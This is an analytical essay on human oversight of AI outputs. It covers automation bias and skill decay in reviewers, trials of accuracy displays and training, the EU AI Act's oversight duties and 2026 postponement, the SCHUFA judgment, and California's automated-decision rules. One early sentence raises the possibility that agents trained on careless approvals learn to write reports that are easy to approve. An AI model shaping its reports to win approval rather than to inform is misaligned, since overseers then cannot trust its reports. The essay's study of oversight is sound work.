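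Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper about industrial automation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. An operator who rarely does the work by hand gets out of practice, yet has to take over in the unusual, difficult situations that the machine can't handle. They argue that AI agents make this worse by producing long records of their actions faster than anyone can read them and by asking for approval so often that people stop paying attention. If developers then train agents on those careless approvals, the agents may learn to write reports that are easy to approve.

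The paper draws on mixed evidence, including programmers' accounts of boredom, research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed automated tests, and a brain-activity study of people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of this concerns inattention during a task. Someone who approves an agent's plan without reading it may still be able to judge it. To show that a skill has decayed, researchers have to test people without AI before and after a long period of using it.

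A study of colonoscopy comes closest. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes how Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors as AI became routine in their clinics. In examinations without AI, the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. However, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect this rate, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. If the doctors had become less skilled, one would also expect them to find fewer adenomas per examination, but that number didn't fall significantly.

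AI can also teach the people who use it. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an AI checked clinicians' notes during visits and raised a red alert for serious problems. The share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those who didn't. The clinicians who saw them seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the AI pointed them out. Part of the drop could reflect better note-taking, since the same AI measured it from the notes. The AI commented on work the clinicians had already done, so they kept practising, which may be why their skills didn't suffer.

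Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed radiologists who initially rejected 30% of the blood clots that an AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Hospital records alone are often not enough to tell which happened, but planting errors in the AI's output would help.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors for this purpose, along with breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. They warn that an employer could misuse the results to monitor staff. When the AI is good, patients or customers may get worse service from reviewers who are practising without it. Practising on old cases with known outcomes avoids this problem.

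### Better displays or more training?

Given such modest results, an organisation might do better to spend its money on the software. The best evidence comes from a second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors who had already received AI training six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, and the suggestions for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each suggestion. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the suggestions (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

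The traffic light was based on the average rating of three language models from different families. This probably worked unusually well because the researchers had inserted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the other models to share them. Other models may also make the mistakes that ChatGPT makes naturally, and the light could then be green. Since every doctor had taken AI training, the trial shows that a display can add to training, but not that it can replace it.

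Mozannar and colleagues compared onboarding, a form of training, with on-screen recommendations. The two gave similar results on a traffic-light task. On multiple-choice questions, people who had only the recommendations were about five points less accurate than people who had neither, though that difference could be due to chance. They also took six seconds longer per question.

Another option is to send people only the cases in which the AI has low confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), this selected 122 questions, of which the AI had got 76 wrong. But showing people the AI's two most likely answers didn't make them much better at correcting those errors. It raised their accuracy by 17 points on the questions the AI had got right, but by only 5 points, which wasn't statistically significant, on those it had got wrong.

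Routing also misses confident errors. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 60 of these errors are among the 200 cases with the lowest scores. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in those 200, they find 48. If they rushed through all 1,000 and caught half, they would find 50. Routing finds nearly as many errors with a fifth of the reading, but the other 40 errors are never reviewed unless reviewers use some of the time saved to check cases with high scores.

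## What law and official guidance require of reviewers

For some systems, the law requires a little of both better displays and more training, so an organisation can't choose freely between them. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act. Its high-risk category includes face recognition that identifies people at a distance, programs that rank job applicants or assess borrowers, and AI in products that need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's current wording, with this year's changes marked.

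The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For a mammography program, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital.

### What the provider must supply

Article 13 requires the provider to write instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in tests, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. "When appropriate", they must also give results for particular groups of people. "Where applicable", they must include information that helps the deployer interpret the output. For a mammography program, that information should explain what a score of 80 means.

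Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the measures used, but doesn't specify which measures to use. As written, it would let a provider report an AUC and leave out calibration. Neither article mentions positive predictive value, which a provider couldn't calculate for every customer anyway. The calculation needs the program's error rates, which the provider knows, and the deployer's base rate, which the deployer knows or can find out. Neither party has an explicit duty to combine the two, so a radiologist at the walk-in clinic could have complete instructions and never learn that most of the clinic's alerts are false.

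Article 14(4) covers the reviewer more directly. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
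- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The duty is to make correct interpretation possible, so a provider may have complied even if a particular reviewer misinterprets the output. The list mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, so a trainer who followed it literally might teach people to distrust everything.

### What the deployer must arrange

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the system's instructions, monitor how it works and, if they control the input data, make sure the data suits the system's purpose. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs include scores, a hospital could use them to check how many outputs in each score band were right, though the article doesn't specifically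 require this.

For remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face caught on camera, Article 14(5) also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. The system's logs must record who they were.

Suppose each of two officers wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. But if they compare the same blurred picture with the same lookalike, they may make the same mistakes, and the figure could stay close to 20%. The second check also causes more true matches to be rejected. If each officer wrongly rejects 10% of them, again independently, only 81% will survive both checks. The word "separately" suggests that the second officer shouldn't just countersign, but the article doesn't specify whether that officer may see the score or the first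 officer's answer.

EU or national law can lift the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate. The police, who are among the most likely users of such systems, may therefore be exempt. When police search recorded images, Article 26(10) still forbids decisions that harm someone's legal position if they are based solely on the system's output.

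### The changes of July 2026

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. In July, the EU postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Its stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for face recognition or recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

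The regulation also weakened Article 4, which has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. The European Parliament and Council explain that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and was a burden on smaller companies in particular.

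The new wording doesn't change Article 26(2), which will still require people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence. But until December 2027, the weaker Article 4 is the only article described here that applies.

Even after those dates, the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. One copy sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. Suppose a company sells a scan-reading program to one clinic in June 2028 and to fifty more in 2029 without changing its design. None of the private clinics would have to meet the Act's requirement for competent reviewers, because the exemption covers deployers as well as providers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

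The European Commission can also limit the duties in Articles 13 and 14 for products that other EU laws already regulate at least as strictly. This power doesn't extend to Article 26, so the Commission can't use it to remove the deployer's duty to choose competent people. Machinery is now regulated almost entirely under its own law, and the Commission has to add matching AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

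### When the score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected a version of the argument that a decision isn't automated if a person signs it. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

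The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. It restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. The court held that calculating the score was itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

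The judges also worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its score, and the bank generally lacked the information to do so. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, safeguards must include at least the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision.

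The court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, as the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The court set no figure for "strongly", and one would be hard to choose. A bank that refuses 95 of 100 low-scoring applicants may be following the score blindly, or its staff may have checked every file and agreed with the score.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses the same problem in its TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper, which doesn't offer legal interpretation, lists 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that no automated decision takes place if a person supervises the system. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police followed the program's recommendation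 in 95% of cases. The paper says this could reflect justified trust but also raises doubts about how independently the officers judged.

### California's test for a human reviewer

California comes closer than the EU to making a reviewer's understanding a legal condition. The state's privacy regulator approved its rules on automated decisions in July 2025 (Wagner, 2025, *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*). Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to issue the required notices (Fisher Phillips, *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*). These businesses must tell people how the technology works and how to opt out or appeal.

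The CPPA's rules on automated decision-making apply only if the technology makes decisions without human involvement. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, human involvement requires a reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who mistakes a score of 80 for an 80% chance of repayment doesn't meet the first condition, so the rules, read literally, would apply to the bank's tool.

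It is less clear how anyone would find this out. During the rulemaking, a commenter asked how to evaluate human involvement in practice, especially in businesses with few staff. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that its definition wasn't too broad, and didn't add a test.

### The argument for a human reviewer

All these rules rest on a similar argument. AI systems make mistakes, and a person can prevent some of the harm if they receive the right information, understand it, notice when an output is wrong, and have the time and power to act. The law should therefore require organisations to provide such a person.

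Each condition is open to doubt. Most model cards on Hugging Face had no limitations section, but those cards were voluntary, and Article 13 may produce better documents. Doctors often miscalculated positive predictive values, and most participants in the heart-sound trial didn't notice the AI getting worse.

TechDispatch illustrates reviewers' need for time and power with an example from Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in public job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

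The argument depends on all four conditions, so small failures add up. Suppose each condition holds 80% of the time when the ones before it hold. The reviewer will then stop only about 41% of the system's mistakes (0.8⁴). Raising any one of these figures to 100% would bring the total only to 51%, so a training course can't make up for a manager who forbids overrides.

The reviewer also has to want to correct the mistake. TechDispatch describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received advice from an AI designed to reduce bias and others from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, a problem that more statistical knowledge wouldn't have solved.

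The paper argues that effective oversight of some systems may require knowledge of the field, such as radiology or finance. It recommends training that covers how the system works, examples of its failures, and whether false alarms or misses do more harm. It also recommends that systems show confidence scores, but its list of training topics doesn't include how to read them.

### Green's objection

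Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. A government can still use the reviewer's presence to justify adopting a flawed algorithm. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, much as the sheriff's office did in the Dillon case.

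California's rules don't cover a tool with a qualified reviewer, and National Law Review describes using one as a way to avoid burdensome compliance work. A business therefore has a reason to declare its reviewers competent, and if it does, people affected by the tool lose the notice and the right to opt out. If the reviewers accept nearly everything, those people are worse off than if the business had admitted that the decisions were automated.

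A defender of the AI Act could reply that the Act doesn't use reviewers as a substitute for a good system. A high-risk system generally stays high-risk when a person checks its output, and its provider must still manage risks and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Article 14 describes oversight as particularly important for risks that remain after these measures. TechDispatch similarly says that oversight should "complement, not compensate for, systemic weaknesses". The reply is good in principle, but in practice it depends on how strictly regulators interpret "appropriate".

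Another reply is that a reviewer who merely signs off need not count as human involvement under the law. The SCHUFA judgment and California's three conditions both allow this, but someone must first find out how the reviewer works, and an outsider rarely can.

Green doesn't propose simply removing reviewers, which could lose what only they know, such as a patient's cough or a suspect's scar. Under Green's proposal, a government agency would have to justify using an algorithm and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm. The AI Act requires less. Under Article 27, public bodies and some companies must describe their oversight measures before they first use a high-risk system, but they don't have to show that reviewers catch its mistakes.

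### What the rules leave open

None of these texts sets a minimum level of statistical skill. Reviewers don't have to show that they can tell a similarity score from a probability, or that they can work out how many alerts are false at a given base rate. The texts also set no minimum time per case, no test for reviewers and no limit on the share of wrong outputs a reviewer may accept.

There are good reasons not to write one standard into law, since a recruiter and a radiologist need different knowledge and a general exam could test the wrong things, as the standard AI-literacy test did on the US Navy course. But "necessary competence" is so vague that an organisation might accept a course certificate as proof of it, even though a course didn't stop the doctors in Pakistan from following bad advice.

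The amended Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on applying Articles 13, 14 and 26, among others. The guidelines could specify, for example, that a deployer should test its reviewers on cases with known answers, including some that the system got wrong.
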